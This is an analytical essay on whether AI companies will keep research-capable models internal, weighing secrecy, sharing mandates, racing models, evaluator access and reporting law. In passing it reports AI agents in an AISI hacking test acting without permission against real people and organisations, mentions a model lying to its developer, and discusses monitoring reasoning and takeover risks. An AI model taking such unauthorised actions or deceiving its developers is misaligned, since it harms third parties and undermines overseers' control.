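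The most common reason for expecting secrecy was competitive advantage, which came up in 12 interviews. Scarce computing power came up in 10, and fear that the abilities would spread to others in 6. Among the reasons for expecting release, financial pressure came up in 10 interviews, and company culture or business models, such as Meta's history of openness, in 6. Another reason, raised in 4 interviews, was that outside customers know far more than an AI company about every field except AI, so the company could gain more by trading with them than by trying to automate their work itself.

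The counts overlap, since one person could give several reasons, and they measure how often a reason came up rather than how strong it is. The reasons for secrecy seem more likely to grow with time. The better a model is at research, the more a rival would gain from it, and the more a company gains from each chip it uses to run the model internally. The financial pressure could ease as companies start to make profits.

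The study's abstract says 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to reserve advanced systems increasingly for internal use. But in the figure that sorts people by their answers, 10 of the 20 with a clear opinion expected internal use, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. Field and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the wording probably accounts for much of it. The abstract covers systems with "advanced coding or R&D capabilities" and includes use by governments, while the figure covers only whether AI companies will publicly release models that meaningfully speed up AI research. Someone who expected companies to sell a weak version and keep the strong one could be among the 17 and still count as mixed in the figure.

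That doesn't fully explain the difference. Even if all six people with mixed answers were among the 17, that would make only 16, so at least one of the 17 must be someone the figure omits or shows as expecting release. The method may also have contributed, because Claude sorted the transcripts for the figures, while Field alone identified the recurring themes, and nobody measured whether a second reader would have agreed. Half is the better number for whether companies will withhold research-capable models, because the figure is about exactly that question.

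The abstract also lists power concentration among the concerns that participants raised most often, but it came up in only 6 interviews. In 17 interviews, participants raised the fear that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. The interviews therefore give solid evidence that researchers expect a good deal of secrecy, but less evidence that they fear a takeover by whoever keeps the ability secret.

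### What companies keep to themselves now

Companies have since done something close to the mixed answer. Anthropic sold Fable 5 in June 2026 but restricted its help with frontier AI development. In August it disclosed a stronger model, Model 2, that it wasn't selling. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes the risk report: "We do not currently have plans to release this model externally". Staff were using the model heavily for coding, work by AI agents and generating data.

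Model 2's advantage is clearest on research, where it beat Mythos 5 by 12.5 points on CoBench. *Anthropic单季收入破百亿，比Mythos 5还强的模型又曝光* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that the test consists of 449 problems from Anthropic's own development work. The model is given only the code and documents that existed at a past date, and has to find the root cause of a problem that engineers solved later. Anthropic left out the problems that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could already solve reliably, so the test is harder than the company's typical work.

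Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index. Mowshowitz estimates that this is about a month of progress, though he suspects that Anthropic built the model for internal work and didn't try to give it a full range of general skills. Anthropic described a noticeable improvement for internal use, but not a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Model 2 is therefore evidence that a company will keep a better research model to itself, but not that doing so gives it a runaway lead.

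It is less clear why Anthropic kept Model 2 to itself. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them. Mowshowitz thinks the model might be too specialised to sell, or too dangerous, or that Anthropic might worry about speeding up others. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but it fits a little awkwardly with the model's heavy use across the company. Customers also didn't get an obvious equivalent soon afterwards. In September Anthropic judged its new Mythos 5.1, the less restricted twin of Fable 5.1, to be comparable at AI research to Mythos 5, which Model 2 had already beaten.

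Like Anthropic, other companies use strong AI agents internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risks from such agents, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Outsiders know about Model 2 because Anthropic named it in a published risk report. Other companies may have similar models that they haven't described.

Public reports are also weaker evidence than they look. METR agreed with Anthropic's February conclusion that automated research posed very low risk, but found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. Most of the reasons given in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concern the survey of 16 staff that Anthropic mainly relied on.

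The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The survey result would have been as reassuring if all 16 people had put the chance at 45% as if they had all put it at zero. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%.

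Five of the 16 at first gave some other answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, but didn't contact the people whose answers implied low risk. It then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges, and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. It also thought the survey's title and opening line, which told staff that their answers would help rule the dangerous level of ability in or out, might have nudged some people towards ruling it out.

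METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic had looked for the wrong thing. Anthropic argued in its report that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. But progress might speed up enormously without full automation if AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the direction. That speedup would let a lone developer pull ahead of its rivals, and a survey about replacing entry-level staff could easily miss it.

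METR accepted the conclusion about Opus 4.6 largely because of evidence from outside the report. METR had tested the model, and customers had used it for months without any credible report that it had automated a risky scientific field. Nobody could have gathered evidence from customer use about a model that stayed inside the company. METR's November assessment did cover unreleased Anthropic models, but METR needed Anthropic's permission, and outsiders can't see much of the evidence. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the earlier review, though it removed nothing.

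METR's review also took a little over seven weeks, from 6 March to 27 April. A company whose research was going ten times faster than usual would make about 17 months of ordinary progress in that time, so the review would describe a model several generations old by the time it was delivered.

### What could limit an exclusive lead

Some people would find this view too pessimistic, because AI developers have had trouble keeping any advantage for long. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If anyone with enough chips can run a model nearly as good as the leader's, a monopoly on research-capable models shouldn't last more than a few months.

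How reassuring this is depends on the pace of the leader's research. At METR's estimated pace for Anthropic, a four-month delay amounts to less than eight months of ordinary progress, which is a familiar kind of commercial advantage. At ten times the ordinary pace, it amounts to 40 months.

A comparison between released models also leaves out models that companies hold back, as Anthropic did with Model 2. Open-weight developers catch up partly by distillation and by reading what others publish. If a leader stopped selling its best model and publishing its methods, they would lose both, and the lag could grow even if they worked just as hard. A group that gets an open-weight model also still needs chips for experiments, so the other large companies would benefit first.

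Money is another reason to doubt that a company could keep its best model to itself. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that "Holding a model back is expensive", and that AI companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and must show investors growing revenue to do so. Anthropic's revenue passed $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $4.73 billion in the first quarter and $787 million a year earlier, according to documents that Bloomberg saw and 凤凰网 summarised.

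But these sales came from models other than Model 2, which staff were already using heavily by the middle of July. A company that needs revenue has to sell something good, and customers will accept its second-best model as long as nobody else offers a better one. The revenue argument therefore gets weaker as the leader gets further ahead of its rivals. A company with a 31-month lead could sell a model two years behind its own best and still have the best product on the market.

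Revenue also makes a company more independent. The same documents showed Anthropic's first quarterly operating profit, on an adjusted basis. A profitable company needs investors less and can more easily turn down sales to keep chips for research. But serving so many customers takes a lot of chips away from research, and a company can't easily take back capacity it has promised them.

The most serious argument for exclusivity is that a lead could give a developer time for safety work. If the leader in the illustration stopped improving its models, the rival, still working at the ordinary pace, would need 31 months to catch up. The leader could spend two years studying whether its models were safe and still be seven months ahead, which no company could do in a close race. If Lermen is right that AI speeds up safety research less than other AI research, time is what safety researchers would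 need most.

The leader has this time only while its rival stays slow. A rival with an equally good research model would cover the 31 months' worth of progress in just over three months. To get its two years, the leader would have to keep rivals from having such a model for most of that period, which means keeping the exclusive access that Forethought warns about.

The leader would also have to spend the time on safety. Anthropic's policy commits it to a delay when it is clearly ahead with a dangerous enough model, but it decides for itself whether it is clearly ahead, and the next leader may have made no such commitment. The first company to build such a model may not be the most careful one.

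A company can delay a model's release without pausing development. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities, while Anthropic was not slowing development broadly. Delaying a release protects the public from misuse by customers. But if the company keeps using the model for its own research, the delay also prolongs its exclusive access, which increases the danger of one developer keeping the ability to itself.

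A leader that stopped would have trouble convincing anyone that it had. Its rivals would see that it had gone quiet and released nothing new, but they would see the same if it were racing ahead in private. They would probably assume it was and speed up their own work.

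## Would a duty to share with rivals slow the race or speed it up?

When a leading company has a research model that only it can use, every rival has a reason to hurry. Several people have proposed removing that reason by making the leader share. A company that has to let rivals use its best research tool gains no lead from it, and may put less effort into building it. But sharing also gives the other companies a better tool, so it could speed everyone up.

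### Three proposals

Internal model transparency, the 2026 proposal from the LessWrong essay described earlier, would require each frontier developer to give researchers at the others access to any model it uses internally. Trusted outside evaluators could get access too. The author would start with a regulation on American companies, because the main race is between them, and thinks it could later become a deal with China. The regulator wouldn't have to judge whether any model is dangerous, but it would have to decide which companies to include and stop them from giving rivals a weakened version or charging so much that nobody uses the access. The author thinks these problems are solvable but doesn't offer solutions.

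In response to Anthropic's restrictions on Fable 5, Jeremy Howard proposed a rule that would bar the leading company from using its best model for frontier research while letting everyone else use it. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," he wrote in a thread that Willison reproduced. Howard doesn't favour a slowdown, and meant the rule for companies that say they do.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, put forward the most sweeping version in *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* describes a future in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group's researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it long enough for the world to prepare.

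The plan includes "total research transparency", which a supplement, *AI 2040 transparency plan*, describes in detail. Companies would develop AI only in special data centres that American and Chinese monitors watch. Almost all algorithms, code and experimental results would become public immediately. Anyone could buy computing time in these centres and get the same access as a frontier company's researchers. The weights, some of the training data and a few other details would stay secret. To keep the weights from leaking, the centres would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second, so a two-terabyte model would take at least 23 days to get out.

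| | Internal model transparency | Howard's rule | AI 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What others get | Use of every model the company uses internally | Use of the top-ranked model | Nearly all the research |
| Who gets it | Researchers at rival developers | Everyone | Everyone |
| What the leader can't do | Keep an internal model to itself | Use its best model for frontier research | Keep its methods secret, or go faster than the agreed limits |

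### Why sharing might slow companies down

In the LessWrong essay's example, Google DeepMind's model is better at scientific research and Anthropic's is better at coding. Anthropic can use its coding model to build a new model that also beats Google DeepMind's at science. Under internal model transparency, Google DeepMind could use the same coding model with its own better scientific data to build the best science model itself. Anthropic would then have paid for a tool that helps its rival more than itself.

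Companies would notice this and prefer to let someone else build the tool while they spent their money on other things. The essay concludes that frontier AI development would slow down without anyone ordering it to.

The AI Futures Project makes the same argument about algorithms. Many researchers want AI systems to keep reasoning in words that people can read, because this makes them easier to monitor. But each company has a reason to study methods that would end this, since a rival may develop them first. If all research were public, a company could see at once whether a rival was seriously pursuing such methods, and it would gain no lasting advantage by developing them first. In the group's plan, the two governments also limit the pace directly, with publication as a backup.

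The LessWrong essay acknowledges that internal model transparency would probably speed up AI progress overall in the short term, because companies that had fallen behind could rejoin the race. Having more companies in the race could do lasting harm, since it's easier for a few companies to agree on a slowdown than for many. In the earlier worked example, access made a rival with a fifth of the leader's chips about three times as fast and cut its lag from about 13 months to 5.

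A duty to share would speed up rivals as soon as they got access. Companies would invest less only after they had changed their hiring plans and research budgets, which could take a year or more. If the dangerous period is a decade away, the drop in investment has time to offset the speed-up, but if it is two years away, the duty would mostly speed up the race.

If companies stop competing on coding models, the author expects them to spend more on other sources of advantage, and chips are an obvious one. Under the square-root rule, AI labour and experiment compute contribute equally to research speed. A company that moved its budget from better AI researchers to more chips would slow its research only if the AI researchers had been the better use of the money.

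### What economists found about research that leaks

Economists have long studied whether firms do less research when rivals benefit from it. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) models two firms that sell the same product. Each unit costs A to make before any research. A firm that does an amount x of research cuts its own unit cost by x and its rival's by a fraction s of x, because some of the knowledge leaks. (The paper calls this fraction β, which has another meaning in the formula for software progress.) The price is a − bQ, where Q is the two firms' total sales. Research costs γx²/2, so doing twice as much costs four times as much. The firms choose their research once, at the same time, and then choose how much to produce.

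More research lets a firm sell more because its costs are lower. But it also makes the rival a tougher competitor, and more so the more knowledge leaks. Setting the extra profit from a little more research equal to its extra cost gives each firm's choice:

x = (a − A)(2 − s) / [4.5bγ − (2 − s)(1 + s)]

The denominator is 4.5bγ − 2 both when nothing leaks (s = 0) and when everything leaks (s = 1), but the numerator falls from 2(a − A) to a − A. So each firm does half as much research under full sharing and spends a quarter as much on it.

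But each firm also benefits from its rival's research, so its unit cost falls by (1 + s)x. This reduction is the same at s = 0 and s = 1, because at s = 1 each firm does half as much research but also benefits from all of its rival's. Costs fall further at values in between, and most at s = 0.5. The table shows this for a = 17, A = 10, b = 1 and γ = 2.

| Share of research that leaks | Each firm's research (x) | Each firm's research spending | Fall in each firm's unit cost |
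|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 25% | 1.80 | 3.23 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 1.56 | 2.42 | 2.33 |
| 75% | 1.28 | 1.65 | 2.25 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Supporters of a duty to share are therefore right that each company would invest less, but progress wouldn't necessarily slow down. In this model, going from complete secrecy to complete sharing saves both firms a lot of money and leaves the pace of progress unchanged, while going from complete secrecy to partial sharing speeds it up.

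Whether a duty to share would slow the race or speed it up depends on how much AI companies already learn from one another's products, papers and former employees. If 40% of the value of their research leaks to rivals today and a duty raised this to 90%, costs in the example would fall by 2.12 instead of 2.32, so progress would be about 9% slower. If only 10% leaks today and the duty raised it to 60%, progress would be about 10% faster. Nobody has measured what share of the value of AI research leaks.

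The effect also depends on the form of sharing. In a later correction, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) explain that s = 1 would mean perfect communication and perfect use of the information, as in merged laboratories. Internal model transparency falls well short of this because rivals could use the finished model but wouldn't get the training methods, data or code. Such transparency would probably end up near the middle of the table, where progress is fastest. Publishing nearly all research would come closer to the bottom row.

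Partial sharing matters more when there are more firms. With five firms in the same calculation, full sharing cuts each firm's research to a fifth, and progress is again the same as with no sharing. If half of the research leaks, though, progress is about twice as fast as with full sharing or none.

Companies that have to share might also decide to do the research together. If the two firms choose their research to maximise their joint profit, each takes into account what the other gains. With full sharing and the same numbers, each then does 2.8 units of research instead of 1, and costs fall by 5.6 instead of 2. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin saw this as a reason to let firms cooperate, because firms in their model do less research than would be best for society. For anybody who wants slower AI progress, it is a reason for concern, because a duty to share that led to joint research could make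 progress much faster than the race it replaced.

### Where AI differs from the model

The firms in this model profit from research only by making their product more cheaply, but an AI that is good at coding is itself a product. The LessWrong essay acknowledges that coding models bring in a lot of money and that the proposal removes only one of several reasons to build them. If sales to customers alone justify the investment, companies won't cut it, and the duty to share will only make their rivals faster.

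Charging rivals for access doesn't solve this. A low price lets companies rely on one another's tools, which is how the proposal is supposed to slow the race, but a price high enough to cover the cost of developing a tool restores the builder's incentive to develop it. The regulator would have to set the price low enough to discourage companies from developing these tools, and builders would press it hard to raise the price.

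The number of companies and their differences in size also matter. The model has two identical firms that each make a single decision, whereas the few frontier developers differ in size and watch one another for years. If all of them waited for somebody else to build the best coding model, each would soon notice, and the one that gains most from a better tool, probably the one with the most chips, would have good reason to go ahead. In the earlier worked example, the same tenfold rise in labour adds 4.8 units of research speed for the leader and 2.2 for a rival with a fifth of its chips. The leader might therefore build the tool even though it had to share it.

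The biggest difference between AI research and the economists' model is the software feedback loop. In the economists' model, research only makes a product cheaper, whereas a better AI model also helps with the next round of research. If a shared AI model doubles what each researcher can do, a company can halve its effort and still make as much progress as before.

A duty to share would also keep the feedback loop going for companies that are behind. The boost from a rented model normally fades, but under internal model transparency the owner would have to supply each new model as soon as the owner started using it.

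### Closer rivals and less caution

Sharing also changes how careful companies can be without falling behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain level of ability and gives up some speed to take safety precautions, and the fastest team wins.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates that the winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster, so 0 means certain disaster and 1 means no disaster. A disaster leaves every team with nothing. The teams differ in enmity, which measures how much they mind losing to a rival. At an enmity of 0.4, a team considers a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster.

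When two teams know each other's abilities, the size of the lead and the enmity between them limit how careful the leader can be. Suppose the leader chooses a safety level of z. The team behind can win only by choosing a level below z minus the lead, so its payoff from winning is just under that amount. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is z × (1 − enmity). Cutting corners is therefore the better choice for the team behind whenever z is greater than the lead divided by the enmity, and the leader can't go above that level without giving its rival a reason to undercut it.

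Suppose that full precautions take two years, enmity is 0.8, and the leader is 13 months ahead. Its lead is then 13/24 = 0.54, so the highest safety level it can choose is 0.68, which leaves a 32% chance of disaster. If it shares its AI model and its lead shrinks to 5 months, the highest safety level falls to 0.26 and the chance of disaster rises to 74%. These numbers are far too extreme to be a forecast, since the model assumes that a team without precautions always causes a disaster. But the example shows how sharing could make AI more dangerous even if no company became more willing to take risks.

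But a duty to share should reduce enmity as well as the lead, because a company that comes second loses less if it can use the winner's model. In the example, the leader could be as careful as before if enmity fell from 0.8 to about 0.31. In this model, sharing reduces danger if enmity falls faster than the lead. The lead would probably fall faster at first, because access shrinks it immediately, while the winner would still get most of the customers and most of the fame.

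More companies near the front would add to the problem. According to the abstract of *Racing to the precipice*, the danger can increase with more teams, with more enmity between them, and with more knowledge of one another. Two teams that learn they are almost level each gain a reason to cut corners on safety. Under internal model transparency, every company could test its rivals' latest models and would know how close the race was.

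### Knowing whether a rival has stopped

The teams in that model can only choose how careful to be, but real companies can also stop, and some of their leaders say they would like to. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

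In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked why it's so hard. In their model, two companies advance at the same speed until they stop, and a company that stops can't restart. Each company earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's improves. A disaster can happen only while at least one company is still advancing, and it permanently ends both companies' profits. The risk depends on how far the more advanced company has progressed.

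If each company sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends. Past a certain point, neither company would want to go on even if its rival stopped, so either can stop there, knowing that the other will see this and stop too. But they stop later than a company whose rival never started. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a company without a serious rival stops at a technology level of 1.9, while two competing companies may go as far as 3.5, where the yearly rate of disaster is almost twice as high. This is a point against sharing, since a shared model puts rivals level with each other.

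But a company usually takes time to learn that its rival has stopped, and the two may not trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suppose that each company might be one that never stops, whatever its rival does. They look for equilibria, pairs of plans that neither company could improve on by changing only its own. There are three possibilities. The figures here come from their formulas, using a set of illustrative values from the paper and an average delay of two years before a company learns that its rival has stopped.

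| Chance each company gives the other of being willing to stop | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both companies race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| 9% to 17% | Willing companies may stop at once or may race forever |
| Above 17% | Racing forever becomes less likely as trust grows; at 50% trust, the chance that two willing companies do so is at most 4% |

These thresholds are low because the example assumes a risk so high that disaster strikes after one year of racing on average. If disaster takes 20 months on average, both companies race forever in every equilibrium unless each believes there is at least a 38% chance that the other is willing to stop. The companies need more trust when the danger is smaller, because a company that stops alone gives up more relative to the risk it removes.

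Getting news of a rival's decision faster doesn't always make companies more likely to stop. A company that would hear quickly loses little by continuing until it has confirmation, and if both do this, neither stops. With trust at about 8% and the paper's original risk, both companies can agree to stop together when news takes longer than about 28 months. At shorter delays, each does better by waiting for proof. Only when news takes less than about 7 months is it worth stopping first in the hope that the rival will follow. A small improvement in openness could therefore make things worse, even if a large one would help. Clark sees the paper as support for ways to share and verify information, as countries have done in nuclear arms control.

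In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model companies that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and there is a risk of disaster only while the best AI is ahead of it. Companies can race or keep pace with safety research. They keep to the slower pace because each knows that if it cheats, its rival will start racing too.

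This threat works less well when companies hide their internal models. A company can race in secret until its rival sees the results, and by then it has a lead that the rival can't remove. The longest detection delay that still allows both companies to keep to the slower pace depends on the risk. The table uses the paper's formula with invented values: racing at full speed raises a company's profits by 50% a year, a rival doing so lowers them by 25%, companies discount future profits at 30% a year, and safety advances at half the maximum speed of AI development.

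| Yearly chance of disaster while AI is ahead of safety | Longest delay that allows both companies to go slowly |
|---|---|
| Below 11.7% | None, because racing always pays |
| 12.2% | About 3 months |
| 13.9% | About 14 months |
| 18.1% | About 4.5 years |
| 22.1% or more | Any delay |

Even where going slowly is possible, it isn't guaranteed, because both companies racing is also an equilibrium at every delay.

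Internal model transparency would greatly shorten the delay, since rivals would get each new model as soon as the company started using it. They still wouldn't see a model in training, which can take three months or more, and a three-month delay is already too long in the second row of the table. In this model of the race, though, a company benefits from seeing its rival's progress, and being able to use the rival's AI adds nothing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could commit to revealing their internal progress, for example by having an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company.

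Neither paper models the feedback loop that makes research-capable models special, in which better models speed up research. Both assume that the two companies have the same top speed, whatever the quality of their models. With the feedback loop, a hidden lead of three months could be worth much more than three months of ordinary progress, so the delays in the table are probably too long.

### Would the frontier stop under Howard's rule?

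The company in second place can advance the frontier by overtaking the leader, and the rule gives that company the best model to do it with. So Howard is wrong that the frontier can't advance, by definition, if the company with the best model doesn't use it for frontier research.

The leader wouldn't stop its research either. The rule bans it from using its top-ranked model, but not from doing frontier research with its second-best model or a rival's model. Even if it gave up those models too, its researchers could go back to working without AI, which in the worked example cuts the leader's research speed to about a third of what it was.

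Suppose the company in second place is four months behind, has as many chips as the leader, and works at the leader's old speed. It catches up after about six months. In that time the leader, at a third of its old speed, has made just under two months of ordinary progress, so the frontier is about four months behind where it would have been. The rule delays the frontier by the length of the original lead because the second company has to cover that lead before it can push the frontier forward.

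Howard's rule would slow progress most when one company has far more chips than anybody else, which is also when that company would be least willing to accept the rule. A rival with a fifth of the chips would need about two and a half years to close the same four-month gap, and the frontier would advance at a third of the old speed until then.

After the first change of leader, the rule no longer slows anyone much. The new leader can't use its own best model for frontier research, but it can use the old leader's, which is almost as good. The old leader, now in second place, can use the new leader's model, which is the best available.

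Howard's other claim, that the rule would reduce the imbalance of power, holds up better, because no company could use its best model to extend its lead while rivals went without it. But the rule would also make second place the most attractive position for research, and companies could take advantage of this by hiding their best models, since a ranking covers only the models people know about. Anthropic kept its Model 2 inside the company. A company that did the same without disclosing the model could use it freely while a rival with a weaker public model held the top rank. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover internal models too, and somebody would need to check them.

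### Companies outside the rule

All of these proposals would be weaker against companies that don't take part. The LessWrong essay predicts that an American rule would slow the race between American companies but shrink their lead over Chinese ones, which could go on automating AI research as before. If that loss is too great, the essay suggests including China, which it says would probably agree because companies that are behind gain from sharing. Each country would only have to check that any model used inside the other's companies was also available to its own.

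Although it's easy to confirm that a rival is serving a model, it's hard to confirm that the model is its best. A company could cheat by serving its second-best model and using the best one in private. Detecting this would take something like the data centre inspections that the proposal was meant to avoid.

The AI Futures Project accepts such inspections. Its main worry about publication is that covert projects would use the published research. It very roughly estimates that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total research transparency, about 47% if researchers worked behind a physical barrier and released only edited reports, and about 14% if nobody could leave or communicate with the outside. The group still prefers full publication, because it worries more about governments writing bad rules with too little information than about covert projects. To limit leaks, it would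 restrict the discovery of new algorithms.

An evaluator at METR likes the idea but writes in *Total research transparency would be nice* that it would be very hard to achieve. Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China. The evaluator expects a more limited system that relies on outside auditors instead.

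A covert project would also need a lot of chips, and the plan depends on governments noticing large data centres. This protection would fail if published research led to a method so efficient that somebody could build a dangerous AI on modest hardware, without a large data centre.

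## Can access be limited so that it spreads oversight but not speed?

Selling a model that can do AI research speeds up the buyers' AI development, while keeping it private leaves everyone else unsure what the company is doing. But testing what a model can do takes far less access than using it for research. A government might learn from a few weeks of tests that a model can run training experiments on its own. A company would need to use the model heavily, and have a lot of chips, to build a better one with it.

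There may be ways to let outsiders examine a model, or use it for some things, without speeding up their AI development much. The options so far are access for evaluators and auditors, early access for a government, access only for safety research or defence, a cap on how much research each recipient can run, and sharing after a delay.

### Evaluators and auditors

The four developers in the early 2026 pilot study gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models wrote before answering. Raw reasoning helps an evaluator spot a model that plans to misbehave, but it is also what a rival would most want for distillation. The companies took little risk in showing it to METR, as long as METR kept it private.

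Because of this secrecy, the public has to take the evaluators' word for what they found. For the autumn assessment of research speed at Anthropic, METR agreed that the company could redact anything non-public. In return, METR could say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

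These are fairly good terms, since readers at least know how much they aren't seeing. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it, so another evaluator might have read it differently. METR's view was also incomplete because, as Lorica notes, it didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

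Some findings are probably easier to publish than others. Publishing how a model lied to its developer doesn't help anyone build a better model, while publishing how a company doubled its research speed might. But outsiders worried about one company pulling ahead most need the second kind of finding.

Evaluators also depend on the company's consent. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI's tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, but notes that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. According to *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about safety. Even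 perfect access wouldn't fix the last problem, because an evaluator can only report. AISI also wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

Testing itself can also cause harm. On 28 July 2026, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a hacking test. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it had run one challenge 122 times across several models, with internet access and with some safety filters switched off. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted without permission against real people and organisations. AISI contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it. Each additional evaluator with a strong model adds a place where something like this could happen, which is a reason to follow Chan and colleagues in testing automated research systems on isolated networks.

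Chan and colleagues also want governments to consider requiring accredited private auditors or a public body to evaluate AI systems before a developer uses them internally. Governments could also station such evaluators in certain companies to audit or even supervise their research. Chan and colleagues compare this with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks.

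An auditor already in place doesn't need the seven weeks that METR took to review a report in the spring. Evaluation before internal use would also cover models like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company has no plans to sell. Unlike the other designs, such evaluation could slow the leader. If a company has a new model ready every 13 weeks and each one waits three weeks for evaluation, the cycle could stretch to 16 weeks, though researchers could keep using the old model in the meantime.

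The drawback is that a few auditors would learn some of the industry's most valuable secrets, and a rival could later hire them. Auditors who spend years inside one company may also come to share its views.

### Reporting and the law on internal use

A developer can also share information about its research without sharing the model. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring standard reports on AI research automation, sent to the government and outside auditors. The reports would cover how much of the research AI does, how fast AI is progressing, how the company decides to expand its internal use of AI, and any incidents involving internal systems.

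The most useful figures might be those on how companies divide research spending among people, experiment compute and compute for running AI workers. Chan and colleagues want these figures because they would improve estimates of *r* and show whether chips limit progress. The figures would also show how much a recipient gains from access, which depends mostly on how well AI labour can replace chips. A government would benefit from having them before deciding whether rivals should get a model.

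Some companies voluntarily publish figures, but these are hard to compare because Anthropic reports the share of research that AI leads, while OpenAI reports how long its agents run. Standard reports would make the figures comparable. Chan and colleagues think the strongest reporting duties should fall on companies at the frontier of AI research ability or above some threshold. Chan's co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, and both companies would have to report.

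Reports would have to come often. AISI warned in its November primer that faster AI progress could outpace people's ability to measure what AI can do, assess the risks, and develop and test safeguards. If a company's research moved ten times faster than usual, an annual report would come after up to ten years' worth of ordinary progress.

Existing law requires much less than this. It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use at all, as Pistillo explains in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system "into service", which could include using it themselves. But it exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, as well as research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service. A developer could argue that both exemptions cover using a model to build the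 next one. One reply is that a model the company's legal department also uses isn't solely for research.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, more clearly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' summary, *New York RAISE Act*, it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

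Chan and colleagues count state laws and the EU's code of practice among rules that either cover internal AI research poorly or don't specify what companies should report. A company could probably obey all of them without telling any official that its research had doubled in speed. Britain has no frontier AI law, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak controls on internal use and training among ten gaps it wants the government to close. British law could have only a limited effect, because American and Chinese companies build most of the strongest models.

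### Governments as gatekeepers

Early access is supposed to give governments time to prepare. If officials learn that a model is very good at hacking, they can start repairing public systems before criminals get the model. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release.

The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the government acted like a licensing authority that same month when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Lawfare article calls the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether it treats companies alike.

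Access before release also doesn't help much with research-capable models, because developers use them internally first. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Under a rule giving officials access 30 days before release, they would first have seen it after five months. They might never see a model like Model 2.

The June action kept the public from misusing the models for 19 days. But withdrawing a model can make exclusive access worse, because the developer becomes the only company that can use it unless a government also stops the developer's own use.

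Requiring officials to approve internal use as well would close the gap, but it would also give them control over every developer's research. Delaying a release reduces a company's sales, while delaying internal use slows its research. Officials could choose which company leads by clearing its models at once and making each rival wait a month. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could let a government abuse its power this way, slowing AI research at every company except a favoured one.

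Governments are also recipients, and they have armies, intelligence services and, in some cases, many chips. Chan and colleagues fear that people with privileged or secret access to frontier systems could threaten existing institutions, for example by targeting key decision-makers with persuasion. A state could also turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and rivals who expected this might strike first. The officials who inspect models could also attempt the kind of takeover that Forethought describes.

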